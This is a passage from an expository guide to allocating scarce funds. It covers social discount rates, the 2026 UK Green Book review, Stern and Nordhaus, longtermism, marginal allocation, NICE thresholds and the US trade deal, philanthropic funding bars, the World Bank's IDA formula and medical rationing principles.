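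Fleurbaey and colleagues want a ranking of outcomes to meet two demands. First, a gain for one of the worst off should outweigh a small enough loss to each of the best off, however many of them there are. Second, large enough gains to everyone else should outweigh a small enough loss to one person. They show that no ranking can meet both demands if it also avoids cycles, prefers outcomes in which everyone is better off, and stays the same when the whole population is duplicated. Leximin fails the second demand, and prioritarianism fails the first.

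One rule meets both demands by giving the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on down to the worst off. With two people, welfare levels of 5 and 5 score 15, and levels of 3 and 10 score 16, so the unequal outcome ranks higher. With two copies of each person, the scores become 75 and 66, so the equal outcome ranks higher. It is hard to see why adding a second, identical group should change which outcome is better for the first.

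People also accept small risks of death for small conveniences, for instance when they drive to a restaurant. Across a whole country, those risks make some deaths almost certain. Anyone who forbids trading a life for many small benefits has to explain why we may build roads. Some of Scanlon's defenders answer that each driver accepts a tiny risk in return for a benefit, whereas the person receiving the shocks faces a certain harm.

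The people in IDinsight's survey who refused to trade a life for any amount of cash seemed to share Scanlon's view. A trustee who agreed with them would choose option B over option A even if A reached a million people for the same money. But A doubles the income of someone living on $500 a year, which is a much larger benefit than 15 minutes of football. The trustee can't work out from Scanlon's case how large a benefit must be before it can count against a death.

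## How much later benefits count, and where counting stops

In the example fund, $1 million averts 20 deaths now under option B, or 100 deaths fifty years from now under option C. A trustee who discounts by 3.27 percent a year would value the two equally, because 1.0327 to the fiftieth power is about 5. The trustee would choose B at any higher rate and C at any lower one. The British government discounted most public projects at 3.5 percent from 2003 until autumn 2026, when it moved to 3 percent, so a trustee using its standard rate would have chosen B before the change and would now choose C.

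### The Ramsey rule

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, derived the formula behind many official discount rates in 1928, when he was working out how much of its income a nation should save. With a term for catastrophes, it is

r = ρ + ηg + L

Here r is the rate at which an extra dollar loses value for each year it is delayed. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly discount for delay alone. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η is the elasticity used in the distributional weights. L is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the benefit.

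The formula comes from valuing a dollar that arrives in year t. The chance that no catastrophe has happened by then is e^(−Lt). People will be e^(gt) times as rich, and since an extra dollar is worth 1/c^η to someone who consumes c, its value is multiplied by e^(−ηgt). An impatient allocator also multiplies by e^(−ρt). The product of the three factors is e^(−(ρ + ηg + L)t), so the dollar loses value at a rate of ρ + ηg + L. Officials usually divide by (1 + r)^t instead, which gives nearly the same answer.

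HM Treasury's guidance *Discounting* (2026) set ρ at 0.5 percent, η at 1, g at 2 percent and L at 1 percent, which gives a rate of 0.5 + 1 × 2 + 1 = 3.5 percent. More than half of that comes from growth. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people will be about 2.7 times as rich in fifty years, and an extra pound will do as much for them as 37p does for people today. The Treasury warns that these figures may not suit foreign aid, because growth and the risk of catastrophe differ between countries.

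### Discounting money and discounting lives

The growth term applies to money. Averting a death does just as much good if the survivor is rich, so HM Treasury told officials to leave that term out for effects on health and life and discount them at 1.5 percent. At that rate, C's 100 averted deaths count as 47.5 now, more than twice B's 20.

The same reasoning applies to D(t), the weight on a date in the formula for W. That formula adds up welfare, and counting doublings of income already allows for a dollar doing less for a richer person. A trustee who used the Treasury's 3.5 percent rate for D(t) would adjust for growth twice. D(t) should include only ρ and L, and B would come out ahead only if they added up to more than 3.27 percent.

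### Why the rate falls for distant years

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that an allocator who is unsure of the right discount rate should use a lower one for more distant benefits. Suppose the trustees think the right rate is either 1 percent or 5 percent forever, with equal odds. Because they want the expected value of the benefit, they should average the weights that the two rates produce, rather than average the rates themselves and use 3 percent.

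| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.760 | 2.79% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.087 | 0.348 | 2.14% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.68% |
| 200 | 0.137 | 0.00006 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

At a discount rate of 5 percent, a benefit two centuries away is worth almost nothing, so nearly all of the average comes from the possibility that the rate is 1 percent. Option C would score 34.8 under this method, compared with 22.8 at a flat 3 percent.

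Another economist, Christian Gollier, pointed out in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present values gives the opposite result, a rate that rises with time. A dollar invested for fifty years grows to $1.64 at 1 percent and to $11.47 at 5 percent. The average is $6.56, which is equivalent to a single rate of 3.8 percent. Gollier and Weitzman showed in 2010 that the two methods agree once the allocator accounts for how rich people will be in each case, and that the rate then falls over time towards the lowest possible one.

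The argument also holds only if the uncertainty persists. If each year's rate were drawn at random, independently of the year before, the averages would imply the same rate no matter how far in the future the benefits came.

Britain adopted falling discount rates in 2003. In the February 2026 guidance, the rate was 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125. Each rate applies only to its own years, so the weight on year 50 is 1 ÷ (1.035^30 × 1.03^20), or 0.197. C is then worth 19.7, just short of B.

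A schedule of falling discount rates can make allocators reverse their plans. Today, officials would discount a delay from year 40 to year 41 at 3 percent. If they restart the schedule in year 30, they will discount the same delay at 3.5 percent, and may drop a project they had approved. Dropping it is reasonable if they have since learned something about growth, but the schedule would lead them to do so even if they had learned nothing.

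### The 2026 review in Britain

In 2025 the Treasury reviewed the Green Book and heard complaints that it was bad at assessing projects meant to transform a region or an industry. That December it appointed the economists Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to examine the discount rate. Several of their eight questions were about the values of ρ, η, g and L, and whether rates should fall over time. Others were about private finance, poorer regions, the environment and transformational projects.

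They also had to say whether the rate should come from a theory of social welfare, like Ramsey's, or from the returns that private investors can get. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* recommended keeping the welfare approach, as did most people who answered the reviewers' survey. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) also kept it, but checked the result against the market. They recommended the following changes for the first 30 years.

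| Part of the rate | February 2026 guidance | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, ρ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity, η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rounding, after comparison with other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| L | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The 2 percent growth figure needed revising because it reflected the years from 1949 to 1999. The adjustment for disasters is new. Some chance of a deep slump makes a guaranteed benefit more valuable, because it might arrive when people are poor and need it badly. These parts add up to 1.875 percent, which the reviewers rounded to 2 percent after looking at their survey, other countries' guidance and government bonds. In June 2026, British bonds maturing in ten to forty years paid 1.7 to 2.2 percent above inflation.

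L stays at 1 percent but now has a different meaning. Officials had used it to cover a mixture of extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in proportions that nobody had specified. A 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe would be very high, adding up to about 40 percent over fifty years. Freeman and Groom instead treat L as a deduction for projects whose benefits are largest when the economy is doing well, because people need them least then. Welfare models suggested a deduction of about 0.5 percent, survey answers were closer to 1 percent, and market returns suggested 1.9 percent. The reviewers chose 1 percent as a compromise, which is reasonable, but they did not measure it.

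Some projects, including the fund's option C, pay off most when things go badly. The reviewers' leading example is pandemic preparedness. For such projects they recommend an L of −0.5 percent, which lowers the rate to 1.5 percent.

The survey respondents strongly favoured discount rates that fall with time, but the evidence for a steep fall was weak. British consumption from 1830 to 2025 didn't vary enough, or for long enough at a time, to lower the rate much. The reviewers found a substantial fall only when they allowed for a possible long period of low growth. Many respondents expected something like this, with growth dropping from 1.5 to 1 percent over the next century. The review therefore recommends 2.5 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.25 percent for years 76 to 125. Beyond year 125, tiny changes in the rate alter the answer so much that officials should analyse welfare directly.

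| Schedule | C's 100 deaths averted are worth |
|---|---|
| February 2026, standard | 19.7 |
| February 2026, standard without ρ | 24.8 |
| February 2026, health and life | 49.6 |
| Review, standard | 25.1 |
| Review, pandemic preparedness and similar projects | 52.4 |

The health figure is slightly above 47.5 because the health discount rate also fell after 30 years. The reviewers want to abolish this separate rate. Officials would convert health benefits into money, let their value rise by around 2 percent a year as people get richer, and then discount them like other benefits. For most projects the change makes little difference. But combined with the special rate for pandemic preparedness, it would make C's 100 deaths worth about 141 now, more than with no discounting. The two adjustments fit together badly here because one assumes that people will be much richer when the benefit arrives,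 and the other assumes that they will be in a slump.

The February guidance also told officials to test very long projects with ρ removed, and to report both results. Freeman and Groom recommend ending such tests and using one rate for any given delay and level of risk. For projects that affect later generations, officials would publish the undiscounted benefits year by year so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. A single rate makes it harder for a department to choose a rate that suits its project, but it also hides how close some decisions are. Under the February schedule, removing half a percentage point of ρ moved C from just behind B to well ahead.

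According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. They cut the headline rate to 3 percent and promised to review it every five years.

### Stern and Nordhaus

In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for deep and rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus, who had built one of the first economic models of climate change, favoured modest cuts at first and larger ones later. Much of their disagreement was about the discount rate.

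Stern set pure time preference at zero, added 0.1 percent for the chance of human extinction, and assumed an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. Nordhaus used pure time preference of 1.5 percent, an η of 2 and growth of about 2 percent, which gives 5.5 percent. Climate damage of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and about $5 at Nordhaus's. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting assumptions into his own model, the recommended carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold.

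Pure time preference and extinction explain only 1.4 of the 4.1 points between the two rates, although most accounts of the dispute concentrate on whether later generations matter as much as we do. The other 2.7 points come from how much richer later generations will be (growth) and how much that reduces their claim on us (η). For a benefit that doesn't shrink as people get richer, such as a death averted, only the 1.4 points matter. C would be worth about 95 with Stern's figures and 47.5 with Nordhaus's, so it beats B either way.

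Nordhaus chose ρ and η together so that r would match actual returns on investments. If a government spends money on a climate project that returns 1.4 percent when other investments return 5.5 percent, it could have left later generations richer by choosing the other investments. This argument is strong when the government would otherwise invest the money for them. If it would spend the money on itself instead, later generations get neither the investment nor the climate project. Market returns also mostly reflect how people trade off spending now against later in their own lives, where spending early harms only the person who does it.

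The economist Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's near-zero time preference but objected to his η of 1. If a country can invest at 4 percent, with no other source of growth and no catastrophe risk beyond Stern's 0.1 percent a year, then under the Ramsey rule it should save enough for consumption to grow at (4 − 0.1) ÷ η percent a year. Growth equals the share of income saved multiplied by 4 percent, so the country should save 97.5 percent of its income with an η of 1, and 32.5 percent with an η of 3. Stern replied that technical progress makes later generations richer without our saving, which lowers the figure a good deal. Even so, anyone who rejects impatience has to choose η with care, because it becomes the main limit on what the present owes to a richer future.

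Later surveys found more agreement about the overall rate than about its parts. In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues, who included Freeman and Groom, published the answers of about 200 economists who had written on discounting. The median rate they recommended for the long term was 2 percent, and 92 percent of the economists could accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. For ρ, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the average was 1.1 percent. Economists often recommended a different rate from the one their own answers implied under the Ramsey rule.

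In 2023 an overlapping team reported that philosophers' answers led to climate policies similar to those from economists' answers, though for different reasons. That is reassuring for a government that only needs a number, but it does little to settle ρ. Economists are experts on growth, but whether a person's welfare matters less because he lives later is a moral question. And a median of 0.5 percent may only mean that some respondents said zero and others said 2.

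### The case for zero pure time preference

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian philosopher, wrote in 1874 that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Ramsey left pure time preference out of his main calculation because he thought it "ethically indefensible" and a result of weak imagination. On this view, a death in 2076 matters as much as one in 2026, just as a death in Kenya matters as much as one in Norway. Even a ρ of 1.5 percent a year makes one death now count as much as about 1,700 deaths five hundred years from now.

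People prefer good things sooner, but this doesn't show that benefits to later generations should count for less. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Matthew Taylor gives the examples of children counting the days to a birthday and adults putting off the dentist. A child who wants a present today is choosing between two moments in her own life, not weighing her presents against those of a child born in fifty years. Taylor's colleague Hayden Holmes adds that people may not even be impatient about health, since many would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier when they are old.

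Kenneth Arrow gave a better argument for a positive ρ. He thought that morality allows people to care more about themselves and those close to them, and that without this permission the present generation would have to make enormous sacrifices for its descendants. Individuals plausibly have this permission, but it is less clear that the trustees of a fund for humankind do, because they are spending money given for everyone's benefit. Partiality also would not produce a constant yearly percentage. People care more about their grandchildren than about their descendants in 2300, but hardly more about those in 2300 than about those in 2350, whereas a ρ of 1.5 percent gives those in 2350 about half the weight of those in 2300.

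Someone who sets ρ at zero can still discount for extinction, because later people would matter just as much but may never exist. Stern's 0.1 percent a year amounts to roughly a 10 percent chance of extinction within a century. The rate is a forecast rather than a value judgement, so evidence can change it, and it can vary from year to year. If the next hundred years are dangerous and the following thousand are safe, the weight on later benefits should fall during the first century and then stay level.

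The trustees also need to avoid counting this risk twice. Option C averts 100 expected deaths, and that estimate may already include the chance that nobody will be alive to save. If so, L should be zero for option C, and without pure time preference its score is 100.

### Infinite futures

If the future never ends, adding up welfare without discounting can fail to rank a better world above a worse one. A world in which every generation has a welfare of 1 and a world in which every generation has a welfare of 2 both add up to infinity, although the second is better. Discounting makes these totals finite, so they can be compared. At 1 percent a year, a welfare of 1 every year forever adds up to about 100, and a welfare of 2 to about 200.

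In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that a ranking of endless futures that meets a few mild-looking conditions must involve some impatience. One of these conditions is that if two futures start with the same first year, removing that year from both doesn't change which is better. In 1965 Peter Diamond proved a more direct conflict between three demands:

- Equal treatment: if two people swap their levels of welfare, the outcome is just as good.
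- Pareto: if someone gains and nobody loses, the outcome is better.
- Continuity: tiny changes in everyone's welfare can't cause a sudden jump in the ranking.

An example shows why no ranking can meet all three. Ada has a welfare of 0. Everyone else belongs to a group, and there is a group of every size. In the group of 10, welfare levels are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In the group of 1,000 they are 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1.

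If Ada gets the top level in the group of 1,000 and each member of that group moves down one step, the lowest member ends up at 0. The same welfare levels now belong to different people, so equal treatment implies that the outcome is just as good as before. Ada has gained 1, and each of the others has lost 0.001. With a group of a million, each member loses only 0.000001, and larger groups bring the losses as close to zero as we like. Continuity then implies that raising Ada to 1 is no improvement even when nobody else loses anything. This contradicts the Pareto demand, which counts such a change as an improvement, so the three demands can't all be met.

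The example needs infinitely many people, because a finite world has a largest group, beyond which the losses can't shrink. An allocator could accept Diamond's theorem and still treat generations equally by giving up continuity, which has less moral appeal than equal treatment. Critics of zero discounting sometimes miss this option and treat the theorem as a proof that we must favour earlier generations. For example, the allocator could compare two futures' running totals of welfare year by year, and prefer the one whose total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This rule ranks a welfare of 2 every year forever above a welfare of 1 every year forever. It can't rank two futures whose totals keep overtaking each other, so the allocator also has to give up a complete ranking.

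In practice, extinction risk keeps total expected future welfare finite, as long as welfare grows more slowly than humanity's chance of surviving falls. If the yearly risk never drops below 0.1 percent, humanity's expected future is at most about a thousand years.

### Fixed time horizons

Many allocators stop counting benefits after some date instead of choosing a discount rate for the distant future. A British algorithm that allocates donated livers, for example, counts benefits over only five years. With a 20-year horizon, the fund's option C is worth nothing, no matter how many deaths it would avert.

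A horizon is equivalent to a discount rate of zero up to the last day and 100 percent on the next. This is hard to defend as a view about people's welfare, since it counts a death on the final evening in full and ignores one the following morning. The usual defence is that forecasts eventually become worthless, which may be true of traffic on a new road. But if the trustees are only half as confident of an effect in year 30 as in year 10, they can halve its expected value, whereas setting it to zero implies that they are certain it won't happen or don't care whether it does.

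A horizon can also distort choices between benefits that start immediately. If the fund counts years of life but stops after 20 years, it credits a two-year-old who would live another 60 years with only 20, the same as a 65-year-old who would live another 20. At a flat discount rate of 3.5 percent, about half the total value of a benefit that continues forever at the same level comes in the first 20 years, so a 20-year horizon leaves out the other half.

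Horizons do have one real advantage, which is that they protect the allocator from claims about the far future that nobody can check.

### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Longtermism is the view that the far-future effects of our actions are among their most important features. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives, if a billion people at a time live on it for a billion years. Suppose someone asks the fund for $1 million to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. If we don't discount later benefits, and we accept the total view that creating happy lives is good, the expected benefit is 10^16 ÷ 10^12, or 10,000 lives, which is 500 times as much as option B. The grant would have a larger expected benefit than B even if it reduced the chance of extinction by three in a quadrillion.

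No study could distinguish a reduction of one in a trillion from no reduction, or from a small increase. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that allocators should not take such estimates at face value. If most projects that a fund considers save between 1 and 50 lives per million dollars, and one is estimated to save 10,000 on very weak evidence, that estimate is most likely wrong, and an allocator should move it most of the way back towards the usual range. This corrects many inflated estimates, but it assumes that past projects are a good guide to unprecedented ones, which longtermists deny.

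A blunter solution is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But allocators can then get different answers by dividing the same spending differently. If each of 100 grants reduces a risk by one in 2 million, a fund would ignore them all, although together they reduce it by one in 20,000, well above the limit.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any way of handling such cases has a serious drawback. Imagine someone who has a guaranteed benefit and is repeatedly offered a swap for one that is vastly larger but very slightly less likely. If they accept every swap, they give up the guaranteed benefit for a minute chance of something enormous. If they refuse at some point, they turn down an immense gain to avoid a trivial extra risk. The only other possibility is to consider each swap an improvement but still prefer the original benefit to the final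 gamble, which makes their preferences circular.

The trustees may avoid this choice by re-examining the 10^16 figure. It is based on humanity surviving for a billion years, which is very unlikely if the danger continues. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's expected future is about a thousand years. If eight billion people are alive at a time and each lives for eighty years, that amounts to about 100 billion future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save a tenth of a life, far less than B's 20. The philosopher David Thorstad has made this argument against longtermists who also believe that the risk of extinction is high. They can answer that the danger is temporary and that humanity will be safe after the next century or two. If they are right, most of the 10^16 lives count again, so the case for the grant depends on a forecast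 of extinction risk thousands of years from now.

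## Turning values into decisions under a budget

Suppose the example fund's trustees choose a flat discount rate of 3 percent. Each $1 million spent on option C then does as much good as averting 22.8 deaths today (100 ÷ 1.03^50), while $1 million spent on B averts 20. The trustees also adopt GiveWell's moral weight of 116 doublings of income per death averted, so option A's 2,000 doublings count as averting 17.2 deaths. With every option scored, the trustees still have to decide how to divide $100 million.

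### The most benefit per dollar

If every $1 million did as much good as the first, C would get the whole budget. But the best projects usually run out. Suppose C's first $40 million pays for the most useful laboratories and stockpiles, and each $1 million after that averts 11.4 deaths, half as many as before. B still averts 20 deaths per $1 million, because there are many more children to reach.

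The trustees should put each million wherever it does the most good at that point. The first $40 million goes to C and the other $60 million goes to B.

| Division of the $100 million | Deaths averted, in today's terms |
|---|---|
| Everything to C | 1,596 |
| Everything to B | 2,000 |
| Half each | 2,026 |
| $40 million to C, $60 million to B | 2,112 |

Comparing average results would mislead them here. If C got $45 million, it would still avert an average of 21.5 deaths per million dollars, which looks better than B's 20. But the last $5 million would avert only 11.4 deaths per million, fewer than it would in B.

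When each extra dollar spent on an option does gradually less good, the last dollar does equal good in every funded option under the best division of the budget. If f(x) is the total benefit of spending x on an option, its slope f′(x) is the marginal benefit, or the benefit of one more dollar. At the best division, f′(x) equals the same number λ for every funded option, and the first dollar spent on any unfunded option would add no more than λ. Otherwise, the allocator could do more good by moving a dollar from one option to another.

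Suppose one program averts 60√x deaths and another averts 80√x, where x is the program's budget in millions of dollars. With $100 million in total, the best division is $36 million and $64 million, which averts 360 + 640 = 1,000 deaths. At that division, another million would avert about 5 deaths in either program. Giving everything to the stronger program averts 800 deaths, while an equal split averts about 990, so a rough division can come close to the best one.

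Funding the projects that avert the most deaths per dollar first can fail when projects are large and can't be partly funded. Suppose an allocator has $100 million. One $60 million project averts 25 deaths per million dollars, and two $50 million projects each avert 22 per million. Funding the $60 million project first averts 1,500 deaths and leaves $40 million, which isn't enough for either of the others. Funding the two $50 million projects instead averts 2,200 deaths.

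### What a threshold should equal

Most allocators never see all their options at once, because proposals arrive month by month. A threshold lets them decide on each proposal separately. In the example fund, the last million goes to B and averts 20 deaths, so the trustees could approve anything that averts a death for $50,000 or less. That figure is their opportunity cost, because money spent on a new proposal comes out of B.

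With a threshold of $45,000, they would fund C's first $40 million, at about $44,000 per death, reject B, and leave $60 million unspent. With a threshold of $90,000, they would approve almost any proposal for C, including the later ones that cost about $88,000 per death. If the proposals for C arrived first, no money would be left for B.

Sellers can also exploit a published threshold. The people running C can avert a death for $44,000, but once they know that the trustees will pay $50,000, they have little reason to ask for less.

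### NICE's range and the trade deal

For about two decades, NICE normally recommended a drug for England's National Health Service (NHS) if it cost no more than £20,000–£30,000 per QALY gained, with higher limits for severe conditions. In April 2026, the range for new medicines rose to £25,000–£35,000, a change the government had announced on December 1, 2025.

A letter from Britain's science department, DSIT (2026), confirms that the government committed to the higher range in a trade deal with the United States. In return, British drug exports enter the United States free of tariffs for three years. Britain also agreed to raise its spending on new medicines from 0.3 to 0.6 percent of GDP by 2036 and to take smaller rebates from drug companies.

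Ministers then gave themselves the power to set NICE's threshold. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) argues that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments. Many of the 203 people and organisations that answered the department's consultation feared political interference, and 76 percent opposed letting NICE change its procedures on a minister's orders without consulting anyone.

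OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* partly supports the ministers, saying that elected politicians should arguably set the threshold because society may want to reward research and economic growth as well as health. But once ministers have fixed a budget, how much health a pound would otherwise produce is a question of fact. They can decide to give up some health in exchange for exports, but raising the threshold doesn't reduce the amount of health lost.

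*Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger criticism that the old range of £20,000 to £30,000 was already too high. NICE's own manual says that the limit should be the opportunity cost of the programmes a new treatment displaces. NICE chose the range by judgement, partly because nobody had measured that cost when NICE began. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* traces the usual American figure of $50,000, and the World Health Organization's one to three times GDP per person, to what people might pay for better health. Willingness to pay could help a government set the size of its health budget, but it is the wrong figure for dividing a fixed budget.

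### What the NHS gives up

Researchers estimate the NHS's opportunity cost by comparing how much local health services spend with how many people die, then converting the result into QALYs. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists results from £5,000 to £18,317 per QALY, all from one core group of researchers. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues use about £13,000, and the health department uses £15,000 in its impact assessments.

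Suppose a new drug costs £35 million more than current care and yields 1,000 QALYs. That is £35,000 per QALY, the top of the new range. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced about 2,333 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS. The patients who lose out are hard to identify, because they waited longer for an operation or had their cancer found later.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues also cite an estimate that the drugs the NHS funded between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs, because patients who took them gained 3.75 million and other patients lost about 5 million. The calculation assumes that other NHS care produces one QALY for every £15,000 spent. Gains and losses would balance at £20,000. The highest published estimate is below that, so it also implies a net loss, though a much smaller one.

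In 2026 a team including Karl Claxton, who led much of the research on opportunity cost, applied the same reasoning to the trade deal. According to BMJ Group (2026), the deal will divert about £45 billion from other NHS care by 2036 and cause 229,000 deaths, unless the government provides extra money.

*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that this estimate counts the health the NHS loses but none of the health it buys. It adds that drug prices often fall by more than 90 percent when patents expire, and that the same method would attribute 110,000 to 130,000 deaths to recent pay rises for hospital doctors, which nobody describes that way. The first two objections are strong, but the third mostly shows that pay rises have opportunity costs too.

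How much the deal improves health depends on whether it brings in new drugs or just raises drug prices. NICE already recommended 91 percent of the medicines it assessed, and expected the higher range to add three to five a year. The health secretary, Murray (2026), told Parliament in July that NICE had already approved nine medicines that would probably have been rejected under the old range. The drug industry's trade association now estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

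Murray adds that companies can't resubmit drugs NICE has already recommended to get a higher price. That protects the NHS from paying more for old drugs, but a company whose next drug would have passed at £30,000 per QALY can now ask for £35,000 without giving patients any more benefit.

Murray rejects the estimate of deaths because spending on new medicines would have grown anyway and future budgets may cover the cost. The second reason doesn't apply to the first few years, because the government agreed the deal after it had set the health budget. Healthcare Management's *Minister confirms £1bn cost of US pharma deal will be met* reports that the health department will pay the initial £1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, that money could have bought about 67,000 QALYs elsewhere, which must be weighed against the benefits of the new drugs. The government has not published its full modelling.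 UA.News' *UK National Audit Office to examine US drug deal* reports that the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, began preliminary inquiries in October 2026.

NICE departs much further from a single threshold for ultra-rare diseases, where it accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. NICE explains that medicines for very few patients are hard to develop and test. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* estimates that each QALY bought at those prices displaces between 6 and 60 others. Anyone who defends paying them as a duty to people the market neglects would have to explain why that duty outweighs as many as 60 years of healthy life for other patients.

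### The funding bars of two philanthropies

GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, both use a minimum benefit per dollar, which they call a bar. GiveWell measures grants in multiples of its older estimate of the good done by giving cash to poor households. Coefficient Giving measures them in multiples of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. At η = 1, a dollar does about 100 times as much good for someone who earns $500 a year, so Coefficient Giving's multiples are much larger.

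A philanthropic funder should lower its bar for cost-effectiveness when its assets grow and raise it when it finds better things to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes both effects. Coefficient Giving raised its bar to about 2,100 in 2023 because its assets had shrunk and it had found better opportunities. By late 2025, the assets of its main funder, Good Ventures, had grown by roughly 50 percent, but the bar fell only to about 2,000 because staff had kept finding good new areas.

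Coefficient Giving also funds GiveWell's recommendations. It chose to give $175 million for 2026 mainly because it expected the last dollar of that amount to do about as much good as the last dollar of its other grants. GiveWell had raised only $307 million of a forecast $421 million from other donors in 2024, so the programs it still had to fund were better than Coefficient Giving had expected.

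To compare the two bars, staff had to convert one unit into the other. They reviewed samples of each other's grants and found that Coefficient Giving's methods give higher scores than GiveWell's, especially for risky grants in policy and research. To correct for this, they used a factor of 1.6, up from 1.18. Coefficient Giving also values health 25 percent more relative to income than GiveWell does, and it now thinks that 77 percent of the benefit of GiveWell's grants comes through health, up from an assumed 50 percent. Multiplying the adjustments for scoring and health gives a combined adjustment of 1.6 × 1.19 = 1.91, which is 44 percent higher than the earlier 1.18 × 1.125 = 1.33. A GiveWell score of 9 is now worth about 2,000 in Coefficient Giving's units.

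Coefficient Giving's bar changed by 5 percent, far less than the exchange rate used to compare it with GiveWell's. The claim that the two margins are equal is therefore a best guess, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges a substantial margin of error. Unlike NICE, though, both funders set their bars by trying to work out what their next dollar could do elsewhere.

GiveWell sets a lower bar for programs that raise incomes, which complicates the comparison. By its standard weights, the last dollar spent on these programs does less good than it would in health.

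### The World Bank's formula

A threshold can leave some applicants with nothing, which is awkward for an institution whose applicants are governments. The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that lends and gives money to 78 of the poorest countries, divides most of its money by formula. Each country gets a base amount of about $20 million a year, and a share of the rest in proportion to

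population × (income per person)^(−0.125) × (performance rating)^3

World Bank staff determine most of the rating by scoring each country's policies and institutions from 1 to 6. According to the World Bank's *IDA Country Performance Ratings*, the quality of public administration makes up 68 percent of the rating, other policies 24 percent, and the progress of existing projects 8 percent.

Two invented countries, Northland and Southland, have 20 million people each. Northland has an income of $500 per person and a rating of 3.0, and Southland has $1,000 and 3.5. Southland's better rating multiplies its share by (3.5 ÷ 3.0)^3, or 1.59. Its higher income multiplies it by 2^(−0.125), or 0.92. Southland therefore gets about 1.46 times as much as Northland although its people are twice as rich, and it would still get more than Northland if they were 39 times as rich.

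The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026) lists earlier versions of the formula and other development banks' formulas. The table applies some of these to the same two countries. It leaves out base amounts and assumes the countries are otherwise alike.

| Formula | Exponent on income | Exponent on rating | Northland's share of $1 billion | Southland's share |
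|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA, 1991–96 | −0.25 | 1.8 | $474 million | $526 million |
| IDA, 2009–14 | −0.125 | 5 | $335 million | $665 million |
| IDA, 2018–28 | −0.125 | 3 | $407 million | $593 million |
| Caribbean Development Bank | −0.9 | 2 | $578 million | $422 million |

IDA's stated aim is to get the most development from its next dollar. It rewards performance partly because of a 2000 paper by Craig Burnside and David Dollar, which found that aid raised growth only in countries with good economic policies. When William Easterly, Ross Levine and David Roodman added more years and countries to the data in 2004, the result disappeared. Money may still achieve more where officials are honest and competent, but the evidence doesn't support an exponent of 3 over one of 2 or 5.

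The formula also gives governments a reason to improve. Northland would increase its formula share by up to 59 percent if it raised its rating from 3.0 to 3.5. But people in badly run countries get less help because of governments they may not have chosen. IDA partly offsets this with separate money for countries in conflict.

The current evaluation will check whether the money reaches countries with better ratings and greater needs. It won't fully test whether dividing the money this way produces more development.

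### Lotteries and points

A transplant surgeon can't divide a heart between two patients. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) examines eight principles for such cases. Two treat people equally (a lottery, and first come, first served), and two favour the worst off (the sickest first, and the youngest first). Two more maximise benefit, by saving the most lives or the most years of life. The last two give priority to people who are expected to be useful or who have been useful in the past.

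They reject first come, first served because it favours people who are well informed, can travel quickly and don't have to be at work. They also reject treating the sickest first. A patient whose liver is failing slowly may be just as badly off over a lifetime as one who is dying today, and when organs are always scarce, there may be no later chance to save the first patient. Many doctors would disagree, since the patient who is dying today certainly can't wait for another organ.

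Lotteries are quick, need little information and are hard to corrupt, but they ignore how much each person would gain. If one patient would live 40 more years with treatment and another only four months, a coin toss saves about 20 years on average, half of what choosing the first patient would save. Persad and colleagues would therefore combine a lottery with other principles. When candidates would gain about the same amount, choosing by lottery sacrifices almost no benefit.

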